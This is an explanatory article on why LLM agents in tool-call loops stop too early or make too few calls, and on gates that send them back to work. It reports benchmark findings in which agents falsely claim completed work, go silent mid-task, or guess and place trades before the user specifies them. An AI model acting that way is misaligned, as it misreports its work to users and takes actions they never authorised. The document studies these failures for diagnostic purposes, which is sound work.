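# Premature termination and under-computation in language-model tool-call loops, and gates that mitigate them

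## How a tool-call loop runs and how it ends

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a command shell, to work on a task. In the tool-call loop, the model calls a tool, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or gives its answer, which ends the loop. Premature termination is a failure in which the agent stops while required work remains that it could still do. Under-computation is a related failure in which the agent makes too few successful tool calls to reach a correct answer. Developers try to reduce both failures with gates, which are checks that run when the model tries to stop and either accept its answer or send the model back to work.

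### From a request to a result

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot look up today's weather or use a calculator. Function calling (also "tool calling") is a convention for giving it access to tools that can do these things. The developer first describes each tool to the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a description consists of a name, a note on when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments. A weather tool might be named `get_weather` and have one required argument, a location. The descriptions go into the model's input along with the user's question, in a syntax the model was trained on.

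If the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model can respond with a structured call to `get_weather` instead of prose. The call holds the tool's name, the arguments (location: Paris) and an identifier. It is only a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model never runs anything on its own. The harness, the program around the model, reads the request, executes the code behind `get_weather`, adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier, and queries the model again. The input now contains the question, the call and a temperature, and the model can answer the user or make another call. A single response may hold no calls, one call or several.

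Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, split the same process into three layers. The model writes the call, a service layer converts the model's output into a structured object, and ordinary Python code executes the function and returns the result to the model. Their agents used this standard set-up, with a calculator for school arithmetic and search tools for factual questions. Much larger systems use it too.

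The harness also has to supply the model's memory by sending the conversation so far with each query. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each new prompt is the old prompt with the latest call and result added at the end, so the prompt grows throughout a run (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). An agent can make hundreds of calls for one request and fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one query. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version when the history passes a set length.

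Leaving such housekeeping aside, the loop is short enough to write out:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    response = model(history)
    add response to history
    if response contains no tool call:
        return response to the user
    for each tool call in response:
        result = run the tool
        add result to history
```

A step is one pass through this loop, consisting of one model response and any tool calls it contains. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, and it may include many steps. Bolin also uses "turn" this way, but GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, and Anthropic's *Agent loop* use it for a single model query. A setting named `max_turns` may therefore limit steps.

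Anthropic's page includes a small example of a complete turn. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file. In the first step, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a line of text, and the loop ends because this step contains no tool call.

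### The ways a loop ends

The text-only reply is the usual ending, but a harness can also leave the loop by other routes:

- The model replies with no tool call. Codex, Copilot and Anthropic's agent toolkit all treat such a reply as the end of the work.
- The model calls an explicit finish tool. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, a benchmark of agents in dialogue with a simulated user, reserve two tools for this purpose: `finish` for a final answer and `message_user` for a question to the user. A related design marks the answer in the text itself. Singh, Magazine and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, have the model enclose its final answer in answer tags, and reward it in training for doing so.
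- The run reaches a limit on steps or tokens. With a limit of two steps, the test-fixing session above would have ended before the edit. Some harnesses report the limit as an error, as OpenAI's *Running agents* describes. Gholami and colleagues instead allow 15 messages of searching and then make one last query for an answer from whatever the agent has found.
- An error breaks the run. The request to the model may fail, or the harness may crash. A tool call that the harness blocks is a milder case, since the model receives a rejection message as the result and can try something else.
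- The harness stops the run for reasons of its own, for example because spending has passed a cap.

Most of the forced endings leave a record of why the loop stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the stop-reason values returned with every successful response from the company's models. Separate values record that a reply hit its token limit, that the context window filled up, or that the model declined the request. Another value, `pause_turn`, means that a loop running on Anthropic's own servers, for a tool such as web search, has reached its iteration limit (10 by default). The developer then knows that the work is unfinished and can send the conversation back to resume it.

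These stop reasons help only if the developer's code checks them. A simple loop like the one in Anthropic's examples continues while the stop reason is a tool call and returns the next other response as final, even if the token limit cut it off mid-sentence. The developer can easily fix this by checking for the token-limit stop reason, but when the model ends its turn normally, no comparable field shows whether it stopped too early.

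### When silence is the stop signal

In the usual design, the loop ends when the model writes a response without a tool call, so the model never has to state that it has finished. That response may be a report of completed work, an answer to only half the question, or, as Bolin points out, a follow-up question to the user. The model might also write that it will now run the tests but include no call to run them. In each case, the harness hands control back to the user.

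GitHub's documentation is unusually clear about the difference between a loop ending and a task being finished, because Copilot emits a separate signal for each. The event `session.idle` always fires when the loop ends, and it means only that the agent has stopped processing. The event `session.task_complete` fires if the model calls a special tool to declare the task done, which it may never do in ordinary chat. GitHub calls the first signal mechanical and the second semantic. Anthropic's stop reason for an ordinary ending, `end_turn`, also doesn't show whether the task is finished. It records only that the model completed its response naturally.

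In the extreme case, Anthropic's models sometimes end a turn with an empty response of two or three tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), typically just after a tool result. One cause is a harness that adds a line of text after every tool result. The history then shows the user speaking after each result, and the model follows that pattern by ending its turn. In Anthropic's example, a calculator correctly returns 6912 as the sum of 1234 and 5678, and the added line is "Here's the result". The user may then receive nothing, although the stop reason is still `end_turn`.

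An explicit finish tool removes some of the ambiguity. In Gholami and colleagues' scheme, the model uses different tools to ask the user a question and to give a final answer, so the harness can distinguish them. *ReAct Agent*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, describes a loop that runs until the model calls a `submit()` tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the harness prompts it to continue or submit, so a forgotten call leads to another step instead of ending the run. But the model can still call `submit()` too early. GitHub evidently expects this kind of error, because when Copilot runs unattended and the loop ends without a declaration of completion, the harness inserts a message telling the model to keep working and not to declare the task complete while steps remain.

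### The clips example and the place of a gate

A question from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, illustrates the difficulty. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many did she sell altogether? Zhang and colleagues use this question to explain their experiments. The run below is invented for illustration.

An agent whose only tool is a calculator is asked how many clips were sold in April and May, given that 48 were sold in April and half as many in May. In the first step, the model calls the calculator with 48/2, and the harness runs the division and returns 24. In the second step, the model replies that the answer is 24, with no tool call, and the loop ends. The right answer is 72, because the agent still needed to add the 24 clips sold in May to the 48 sold in April.

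A harness would have trouble detecting the error here. The call was well formed, the calculator worked, 24 is the correct value of 48/2, the final answer agrees with the last tool result, and the run hit no limit or error. The only defect is that 24 is the number of clips in May, which is not what the user asked for. Detecting this requires comparing the answer with the user's question.

Counting calls would not reliably show whether a run ended too early either. The model could have reached 72 in one call by sending the calculator the whole expression, 48 + 48/2. Zhang and colleagues found that their agents averaged about 1.05 to 1.45 calls per question on GSM8K problems, most of which had distracting sentences added. The model with the lowest average, Qwen3-32B, still answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, so a single call must often have been enough. A rule requiring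 at least two calls would catch the bad run above but would also delay many good ones.

A gate acts between the second step and the user. The model has produced a reply without a tool call, and the plain loop would return it at once. With a gate, that branch of the loop becomes:

```
    if response contains no tool call:
        if gate(history) = commit:
            return response to the user
        otherwise:
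            add a request to continue to history
            go on to the next step
```

If the gate commits, the user gets the wrong total, 24. If it continues, the harness adds a message asking the model, for example, to check whether it has completed every step of the calculation. If this works, the model calls the calculator with 48 + 24, receives 72 and replies with 72. That reply contains no tool call, so the gate runs again and should now commit. The harness also needs to limit how many times the gate can continue the loop, which could otherwise run indefinitely.

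Copilot's unattended mode has a crude gate that checks only whether the model has declared the task complete. The UK AI Security Institute's software has an optional gate that uses much more information. It can score a submitted answer and let the model try again if the answer is wrong. This is possible in an evaluation because the evaluator has the answer key. In ordinary use the correct answer isn't available, so the gate must work from the record of the run, such as the question, the calls, their results and the proposed answer. G-STEP, a small trained gate that Zhang and colleagues built, uses such records to estimate whether more work would help.

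A gate that works from traces will sometimes commit to a wrong answer, such as 24, or send an agent that has correctly answered 72 back to work. This second error, a false continuation, wastes at least one step. In the worst case, the model treats the request to continue as a sign that its answer was wrong, adds or halves something again, and ends on a wrong number it would not have given without the gate. Even a justified request to continue may not fix the answer, since the model may divide 48 by 2 again and return the same 24.

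The value of a gate therefore depends on how often agents stop too early and why, because asking a model to continue helps only if it can do the missing work. It also depends on whether the gate corrects more answers than it makes wrong, both on the tasks it was designed for and on others.

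## What counts as stopping too early

A definition of premature termination has to exclude two cases. In the first, an agent does all the required work but gives a wrong answer because it made a mistake along the way. In the second, an agent has good reason to stop before finishing, as when it is asked to buy shares in an unnamed company and stops to ask which one.

### A formal condition and what it leaves out

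Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, present AgentScope, a program that reads the record of a failed run and identifies the step and type of the failure. They distinguish ten types and write each one as a formal condition on the record. Their condition for premature termination is, in simplified notation:

```
premature = not goalMet(last output, endReq(history))
```

The function `endReq` collects the requirements for ending from the first step in the record that has an instruction about when to end. It also adds any labels the final output must contain, such as "Exact Answer" or "Confidence". `goalMet` is a judge, typically a language model, that checks whether the last output meets those requirements.

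The verdict depends heavily on how fully `endReq` states the task. In the clips example, the agent answered 24 when the total for April and May was 72. A competent judge will reject 24 if the requirement is "the total for both months", but 24 passes if the requirement is only "a number".

The condition also applies only to the last output. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix failing tests and the agent replies that all tests now pass, without having edited anything. The reply meets the requirement even though the agent hasn't done the work. AgentScope separately checks for claims about tool results that don't appear in the record, but it classifies them as a different type of failure.

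Finally, the condition does not account for whether the agent could have done more. An agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible has not met the goal, so the formula counts its stop as premature. The earlier two-part definition excludes this stop because it requires both that required work remains and that the agent could still do it.

"Required" covers the user's request and any standing instructions. "Could" covers the tools, information, permissions and budget the agent has when it stops. The judge must look at both the closing message and what the run achieved.

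Judges that reliably identify how a run failed are hard to build. To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues inserted failures of known types into successful runs, producing 303 failed runs. With GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, AgentScope identified the right type in 42 to 46% of them. The same models identified it in 18 to 21% when given the list of types and asked to judge the whole run at once. These figures cover all ten types, but they suggest that a language model's verdict of "stopped too early" needs checking.

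Part of the difficulty is that an early stop can result from an earlier error. On a second set of failed runs, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 often attributed the failure to a late step, such as submitting the answer or stopping, where human annotators had marked an earlier mistake in the same chain of errors.

### Continuing after the final answer

The opposite error is to keep working after the task is done. Bi and colleagues call this a termination miss, and they count one when the agent does something else, such as reasoning or calling a tool, after producing a final answer. Checking for it requires only the order of events, not a statement of the goal.

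Taken literally, the condition is too broad. It would cover an agent that gives an answer, checks it and corrects a mistake. It would also cover every run in which a gate sends the agent back to work, because the agent then acts after proposing an answer. With a gate in place, only an answer that the gate has accepted should count as final.

A termination miss also differs from a step loop, in which the agent repeats the same steps without progress. A step loop can happen before the agent has produced any answer.

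### Four ways to stop short

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of exception in agent systems. It treats "Stopping Too Early" as a single type that can arise in planning or in execution, but the term covers several behaviours that a gate would need to handle differently.

Many of the examples below come from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of tool calling. In its multi-turn part, a simulated user makes a series of requests. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines how models behave in these conversations and how the benchmark scores them.

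An agent can falsely claim to have finished. Liu and Han looked at turns where the model lacked something it needed and did not attempt the requested change. A language model judged that about 5% of the replies in these turns treated the work as done or the missing value as known. A gate can't detect this form of early stopping from the closing message alone, so it has to compare the message with the tool results.

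An agent can also hand control back to the user midway through a task. In one BFCL conversation, the user asks for 100 shares at $150 and names the stock, Apple, only in the next message. Qwen3.5-9B rightly asked which stock to buy but, once told, checked the price and the account and never placed the order. In another conversation, GPT-5.4 asked for a missing stock symbol, received it and handled the next two turns correctly. It then produced nothing for the next three turns, when it should have bought shares, looked up the order and sent a message.

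A third form is giving up after an error. If a tool times out, the agent can often wait and retry or use another service, both of which Zhou and colleagues list as standard remedies. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for *Switchcraft*, a study of software that chooses a model for each request. Depending on the model, 12 to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call. Most of the models had to keep making calls even after finishing, so some of those failures may have come too late to matter. For Kimi-K2.5, which usually stopped on its own, the figure was 17.5%. An agent that always quit at the first error would have failed many of these turns.

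Lastly, an agent can answer from partial evidence. Asked for the cheapest of five flights, it might check two prices and name the lower one. It has made no false statement about its work, and the answer may be right by luck. This form of early stopping overlaps with under-computation.

### Hard cases

**Stopping to ask a clarifying question** is not premature when the user has not said which stock to buy. No tool can reveal the user's choice, and a real order may be impossible to reverse. The agent may still have useful work to do before asking. In the Apple conversation, Qwen3.8-Max first made four read-only calls, which showed that the order would use $15,000 of a $16,000 balance. It then wrote that it would not guess the symbol.

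A question is premature if the agent already has the answer. Liu and Han checked by hand the BFCL conversations that are supposed to lack a piece of information, and found several where the "missing" value appeared earlier in the dialogue. An agent that asked for it again would be asking the user to do work it could do itself. Asking the user to confirm an order whose details are all settled is usually premature too, unless the agent's instructions require confirmation.

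Some requests mix possible and impossible work. In one, the user wants the car doors locked and the parking brake set, but the door-locking function is unavailable. An agent that reports the missing function without setting the brake has stopped too early on the brake request. But under BFCL's task definition, the agent should make no tool call on such a turn. Liu and Han found 27 cases of this kind and scored them twice, once penalising any change to the environment and once allowing steps that didn't depend on the missing item.

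**Refusing when the needed tool is missing** is legitimate if the remaining tools can't do the job, but often they can. For example, an agent without a command to move a file can copy it, check the copy and delete the original. If the user's request permits that workaround, stopping is premature under the two-part definition, although under BFCL the agent should report the missing tool. If the workaround carries risks the user hasn't accepted, the agent should ask first.

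Whether a stop is premature can also change during a conversation. BFCL restores the missing function on the next turn, and an agent that keeps declining after that is leaving possible work undone. A refusal on safety grounds depends instead on what the agent is permitted to do. In one conversation, GPT-5.4 declined to use a password that the user had pasted in plain text. That stop is not premature if the agent's rules forbid using such passwords; otherwise, the refusal would need another valid reason.

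An agent that reports a task as impossible has not stopped too early if it has good grounds. Searching one of ten folders is not good grounds for declaring a file missing. Some benchmark tasks are impossible because of faults in the set-up. In 98 of the 745 long-context turns in the Switchcraft study, an error in rebuilding the simulated file system made every model fail before its first call. Falsely claiming success on an impossible task is a serious failure, but more steps would not fix it.

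When a user would accept a partial result, whether stopping is premature depends on what the user asked for. Stopping at three examples is fine if the user said three would be enough, but premature if the user asked for ten, even if they later accept three. A gate runs before the user reacts, so it can use only what is known when the agent stops. Stopping with a partial result is also justified when a tool is down and the rest can't be done, whether or not the user is happy with it.

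### How BFCL scores a stop

BFCL's multi-turn part has 800 items, in four categories of 200 that are built from the same scenarios. Each item is a scripted conversation in a simulated setting, such as a trading account or a file system, with a reference list of the calls expected on each turn.

| Category | What the model faces | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| `base` | All needed information and tools | Make the calls |
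| `long_context` | Nothing withheld, but far more material to read | Make the calls |
| `miss_func` | A needed function is unavailable for one turn | Ask or report the gap, with no call |
| `miss_param` | The user leaves out a needed value on one turn | Ask for it, with no call |

As Liu and Han describe it, the scorer works through each conversation turn by turn:

- If the reference contains a call on a turn and the model makes none, the whole item fails. They name this the empty-turn rule.
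- If both contain calls, the scorer compares the resulting state of the simulated environment with the reference. It also checks that the model has obtained the same return values.
- If the reference contains no call, the scorer skips the turn.

The skipped turns are the ones where the model should ask for missing information. BFCL's developers added a check for these turns in October 2024 and removed it eight days later, saying they would instead test whether the model performs correctly once it has that information.

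The empty-turn rule catches real premature stops, including GPT-5.4's three blank turns, but it also penalises some stops that are not premature. The scripted user reads fixed lines and can't answer questions, so a model that asks a reasonable second question may fail the item. In the Apple conversation, Qwen3.6-27B correctly guessed which stock the user wanted and placed the order before the user named it. When the user then named it, the order already existed and the model made no further call. The scorer failed the model for that empty turn, but its mistake was the guess, which it made on a turn that the scorer skips.

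Other models made such guesses and passed. GPT-5.4 had tried to change the environment on the skipped turn in 16.4% of the `miss_func` and `miss_param` items it passed. For the small model gemma-4-E4B-it, the share was 45.1%.

Liu and Han tested how this affects scores by instructing GPT-5.4 to act immediately when it had enough information, and not to ask questions or refuse. The model's score rose by 13.5 points on `miss_param`, 16 points on `miss_func` and 23.5 points on a set of matching `base` items. In about 55% of the 83 conversations that changed from fail to pass, the model had previously terminated early by going silent on a later turn, and no longer did so with the instruction. However, the share of skipped `miss_param` turns on which it tried to change the environment doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%. The instruction made the model finish more work but also act more recklessly, and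 the official score captured mainly the first effect.

To measure both errors, Liu and Han paired each incomplete request with its complete version from `base`. They kept 223 pairs in which the right response to the complete request was to change something, and calculated:

```
decision accuracy = (share of complete requests acted on
                     + share of incomplete requests held back on) / 2
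```

A model that always acts or never acts has a decision accuracy of 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its decision accuracy of 80.7% was the highest of seven models, although it ranked sixth by official score on the same items. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest official score but came fifth on decision accuracy because it held back on only 56.5% of the incomplete requests. The top models were close together, so their exact order is uncertain. The measure covers a single decision and does not show whether a model went on to finish the task.

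BFCL's scorer also makes mistakes unrelated to stopping. It failed a model for writing "32.0 PSI" where the reference had "32 PSI", and the audit found 31 items with faults such as wrong reference answers. A failed item is therefore weak evidence of premature termination until someone has looked at the run.

### Calls that the harness cannot read

A run may also end early because the harness fails to detect a call that the model made. The parser, which turns the model's text into a structured call, works only with a particular format. If the model writes the call in another format, the harness receives an ordinary reply with an empty list of calls, and the turn ends.

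Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured the effect with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model. They first used the parser that the serving software's documentation specifies for the wider Qwen2.5 family. That parser looks for calls inside certain tags, but the model wrote its calls as plain structured data without the tags. Wang and Sang then switched to a parser and prompt template made for this model, leaving its weights unchanged.

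| Test | Measure | Documented set-up | Matched set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL `multi_turn_base`, 100 items | Items with an executed call | 0 | 98 |
| BFCL `multi_turn_base`, 100 items | Items passed | 0 | 19 |
| τ-bench retail, 115 tasks | Calls executed | 0 | 636 |
| τ-bench retail, 115 tasks | Tasks solved | 7 | 10 |

In τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, 789 responses under the documented set-up contained text that looked like a tool call but went unread. Fixing this gave the agent access to its tools, but the number of tasks it solved changed by only three, which could be chance. On BFCL the gain was clear, though the model still failed 81 of 100 items. The unread calls had hidden both the model's attempts to act and its other weaknesses.

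The fault lay in the combination of parser and template, not in the parser itself. On a sample of 200 BFCL items, changing only the parser or only the template recovered no calls, while changing both recovered calls in 196. Wang and Sang also replayed 4,254 first responses from their experiments and found none that the parser had wrongly rejected.

The error can also distort comparisons between models. On a set of programming problems, the share of responses containing an unread call rose from 0% for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model to about 80% for the largest. The harness reported zero calls for all five models, which hid this difference.

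These runs meet the definition of premature termination, since work remained and the agent could have done it with a working harness. But they ended because the harness couldn't read the model's tool call, so a gate that only prompts the model to continue will probably produce another unreadable call. The remedy is to inspect the raw response text and fix the format mismatch, ideally before counting any early stops.

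### When every response must contain a call

Forbidding replies without a tool call can cause problems, as the Switchcraft experiment shows, even though it appears to cure premature termination. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on 1,490 BFCL turns, using a harness that required a call in every response and cut off each turn after 21 calls.

Seven of the models never ended a turn themselves and ran to the limit. GPT-5.3-chat, for example, repeatedly called `echo`, which prints text, to report its answer. The service running Kimi-K2.5 did not enforce the requirement, and that model ended 97% of its turns with an ordinary reply, after a median of three calls.

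The harness executed and scored the extra calls, so a model could solve a task and then spoil it. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Kimi-K2.5 ranked second of the eight models on the multi-turn test items, with 68% correct, despite coming last on the full test set with 36%. Being able to stop may have helped it, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The effect on cost is clearer. For the seven models that ran to the limit, a multi-turn request cost 130 to 320 times as much as a single-turn request, compared with 21 times for Kimi-K2.5.

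Requiring a tool call thus replaced stopping too early with stopping too late. An explicit finish tool, like `submit()` in the UK AI Security Institute's software, avoids this problem because the model can call it to meet the requirement and end the run.

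## Under-computation and the cost of the function-calling format

The clips agent stopped at 24 without making the final addition. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of failure under-computation, meaning too few successful tool steps to complete the reference computation, the series of calculations that leads to the correct answer. It was the most common failure when they gave three models a calculator and a set of school arithmetic problems. The same models did much better without the calculator, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that much of the drop in performance came from the function-calling protocol, in which a model writes structured calls and reads back the results.

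### Six labels for a wrong answer

Under-computation is one of six labels that Zhang and colleagues use to classify wrong answers. They label only wrong answers and give each one a single label, using a fixed order of priority. The table follows the order in which they list the labels, with invented examples based on the clips question.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Under-computation | Too few successful tool steps for the reference computation | Calculates 48/2 and answers 24 |
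| B. Tool-execution error | At least one call fails or returns invalid output | Sends a malformed expression and gets an error |
| C. Evidence drift | Evidence score below 0.5 | Adds clips that somebody else sold |
| D. Integration failure | The last tool result is correct but the answer is not | Receives 72 and answers 24 |
| E. No successful output | No call produces a usable result | The calculator times out on every call |
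| F. Planning mismatch | A coherent but wrong plan, despite adequate evidence and working tools | Doubles 48 instead of halving it |

For the evidence score, the agent names the sentences it relied on. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the agent names most of the relevant sentences and few irrelevant ones.

The order in which the labels are checked matters because a run can fit more than one. Suppose an agent takes a number from an irrelevant sentence, makes one call with it and stops. If under-computation is checked first, this run gets label A, even though a second call would only have continued the calculation from the wrong number.

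Under-computation accounted for 58.4% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B, 69.8% of those from Qwen3-32B and about 51% of those from GPT-4.1-mini. The paper does not report how often correct runs also had too few tool steps, which is needed to interpret these shares. Qwen3-32B averaged only 1.05 calls per question, so it may have had too few tool steps almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.41 calls, so its correct and wrong runs could differ more in this respect.

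### Too few calls and stopping too soon

Under-computation and premature termination coincide in the clips example, since the agent could have made the missing call. They can also come apart:

- An agent adds up a month of expenses in thirty correct calls and stops without emailing the total, which the user had asked for. It has stopped too early, but the computation is complete.
- An agent calculates 48/2 and then runs into a limit of one step. It has made too few calls, but it could not have continued.
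- An agent calculates 48/2, adds 48 to the result in its own text and correctly answers 72. It has made fewer tool calls than the reference computation has steps, and nothing is wrong.
- An agent sends the calculator 48 + 48*2 and answers 144. A simple count of calls would suggest under-computation, but the agent did the whole calculation in one call and got the plan wrong.

### Arithmetic and document questions with added noise

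Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether tools still help when the input contains distracting material. They used 500 problems from GSM8K and 357 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which answering a question means combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the distracting sentences, which were of four kinds:

- background on the topic, such as a remark that shops sell clips in bulk
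- paraphrases of the facts in the question
- similar events involving other people, such as clips sold by someone called Marcus
- vague or hedged versions of the facts, such as a report that Natalia may have sold some clips.

Each question appeared in its original version and in four others, each with a different kind of distractor. This gave 2,500 arithmetic items and 1,785 document items. On HotpotQA the agents could search for sentences, read them, compare values and calculate.

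Even on the original arithmetic problems, which had no distractors, accuracy was lower with tools than with plain reasoning, by 39.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 16.4 points for Qwen3-32B and 17.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The distractors therefore do not explain the gap. Across the four distracting versions, the gap narrowed to averages of about 32, 15 and 13 points, because the distractors somewhat reduced the accuracy of plain reasoning and left that of the tool agents roughly unchanged.

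### From plain reasoning to real tools

To find out where the accuracy went, Zhang and colleagues ran each model under four conditions, each adding one part of the tool-calling process:

1. **Plain reasoning.** The model has no tools and reasons step by step before answering.
2. **Function-calling style.** The prompt has the function-calling format, but the model still has no tools.
3. **No-op tool.** The model makes calls and receives replies in the usual way, but each reply is a placeholder with no useful result.
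4. **Real tools.** The calls return real results.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44 | 91.40 | 90.72 | 74.79 | 84.15 | 87.06 |
| Function-calling style | 84.84 | 78.56 | 86.76 | 70.92 | 83.98 | 85.66 |
| No-op tool | 30.64 | 50.92 | 48.84 | 56.69 | 82.07 | 84.87 |
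| Real tools | 52.08 | 75.76 | 76.60 | 72.32 | 83.03 | 86.44 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is the total effect of using tools. It splits into three parts:

```
style cost        = accuracy(function-calling style) - accuracy(plain reasoning)
protocol overhead = accuracy(no-op tool) - accuracy(function-calling style)
computation gain  = accuracy(real tools) - accuracy(no-op tool)

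total effect = style cost + protocol overhead + computation gain
```

For Qwen3-4B on arithmetic:

```
style cost        = 84.84 - 85.44 =  -0.60
protocol overhead = 30.64 - 84.84 = -54.20
computation gain  = 52.08 - 30.64 = +21.44

total effect = -0.60 - 54.20 + 21.44 = -33.36 points
```

On this reading, adopting the format barely lowered the model's score, the protocol overhead of using tools lowered it by 54 points, and the calculator's results raised it by 21. Protocol overhead was also the largest loss on arithmetic for the other two models, at 27.64 points for Qwen3-32B and 37.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3-32B lost a further 12.84 points to style, much more than the others.

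On HotpotQA the total effect was small, between −0.62 and −2.47 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover from a poor search by using partial evidence or what it already knows, whereas one bad step ruins a chain of arithmetic. The effect may also have been small because the model's input already contained the documents under all four conditions, so the model lost little when the search tool returned nothing.

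The two sides of the formula are always equal because the two middle accuracies cancel. Whether "protocol overhead" is the right name for the 54 points depends on what else changed between the conditions.

### Tracing each wrong answer

Gains on some questions could cancel out losses on others in the averages, so Zhang and colleagues also traced each wrong answer in the real-tools condition to the earliest condition in which the model got that question wrong.

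| Test and model | Wrong answers | Already wrong with plain reasoning | First wrong with function-calling style | First wrong with no-op tool | Wrong only with real tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 1,198 | 20.6% | 11.4% | 58.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 606 | 24.1% | 24.9% | 45.5% | 5.4% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 585 | 30.3% | 12.1% | 44.6% | 13.0% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 494 | 77.3% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
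| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 303 | 73.3% | 7.6% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 242 | 62.8% | 28.5% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

They add up the last three columns and call the total protocol-induced error, which makes up 70 to 79% of wrong answers on arithmetic. That total is slightly too high because the last column holds questions the model answered correctly until the tool began returning real results. Without that column, the range is 57 to 70%. The method will also attribute to the protocol some changes from right to wrong that happened only because a model's answers vary from run to run.

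The under-computed answers look much like the rest. Of Qwen3-4B's 700 under-computed answers, only 20% were also wrong with plain reasoning, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 36% for GPT-4.1-mini. So when these agents stopped after too few calls, the model could usually solve the problem without tools. G-STEP targets these cases. On HotpotQA, most of the wrong answers were also wrong with plain reasoning, so a gate has much less to recover.

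### Handing the agent the answer

Each of three further conditions changed one part of the real-tools set-up. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues call OracleCalc, any call to the tool returned the correct final answer. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 52.08% to 89.20% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.76% to 93.40% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1-mini improved only from 76.60% to 82.24%, well below the 90.72% it achieved by plain reasoning.

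Under-computation disappeared for both Qwen models in the OracleCalc condition, but this follows almost directly from the set-up, because a single call returns the answer and so completes the computation. OracleCalc therefore gives an upper limit on what better tool use could achieve, but it does not show that the agents would reach that limit if they made more calls.

The errors that remained were mostly integration failures, in which the model had the right result and reported something else. This also happens with ordinary tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examines wrong answers from four models on four difficult datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, in at least 15% of the errors the tool's output was correct but the model kept to its own wrong reasoning. A gate that asks for another calculation could well fail on such runs, since the correct result is already in the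 record.

A second condition, OracleEvid, replaced the distracting input with clean evidence. It barely helped Qwen3-4B (52.48%) and slightly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy, while Qwen3-32B gained four points. For Qwen3-4B, evidence-drift cases fell to zero and under-computation cases rose from 700 to about 924, but the number of wrong answers hardly changed. Some runs may have been relabelled from evidence drift to under-computation, which would be odd if the scheme tests for under-computation first. Or the shorter input may have led the model to stop sooner, as its average number of calls fell from 1.41 to 1.25. Either way, the labels describe what a failed run looked like and are poor evidence of its cause.

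The last condition allowed only one step with tools, but the model could make several calls in that step. Qwen3-4B lost 4.4 points and GPT-4.1-mini 3.7, while Qwen3-32B lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues infer that further steps help mainly weaker models. But Qwen3-32B almost never took a further step when it was free to, so the limit removed very few steps. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the model were made to continue.

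### What the calculator adds

Zhang and colleagues explain the poor return on tools by what they call capability overlap. They take the questions that an agent answered correctly with real tools and incorrectly with the no-op tool, and calculate the share that the same model also solved by plain reasoning:

```
overlap = tool-benefited questions also solved by plain reasoning
          / all tool-benefited questions
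```

On arithmetic, the overlap was 89.6% for Qwen3-4B (603 of 673 questions), 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining questions, where the tool supplied something that plain reasoning had not, numbered only 70 of the 2,500 arithmetic items for Qwen3-4B, 40 for Qwen3-32B and 36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

High overlap is partly to be expected on an easy test. Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% of all the arithmetic items by plain reasoning, so a random selection of them would show an overlap of about 85%. On HotpotQA, which is more informative, GPT-4.1-mini solved 87% of the questions by plain reasoning but only 56% of those that benefited from tools. Its tools therefore helped disproportionately where reasoning alone had failed, although only 57 questions benefited from tools.

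The arithmetic result still supports the modest conclusion that a calculator is of little use to a model that can already do the sums, so if using it hurts performance at all, the net effect will be a loss. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) similarly concluded that many tool calls were redundant, based on accuracy on mathematics when the internal activations of five models were altered to suppress calls. But on a task that required the model to recover details missing from a user's request, suppressing calls substantially lowered the scores of all five.

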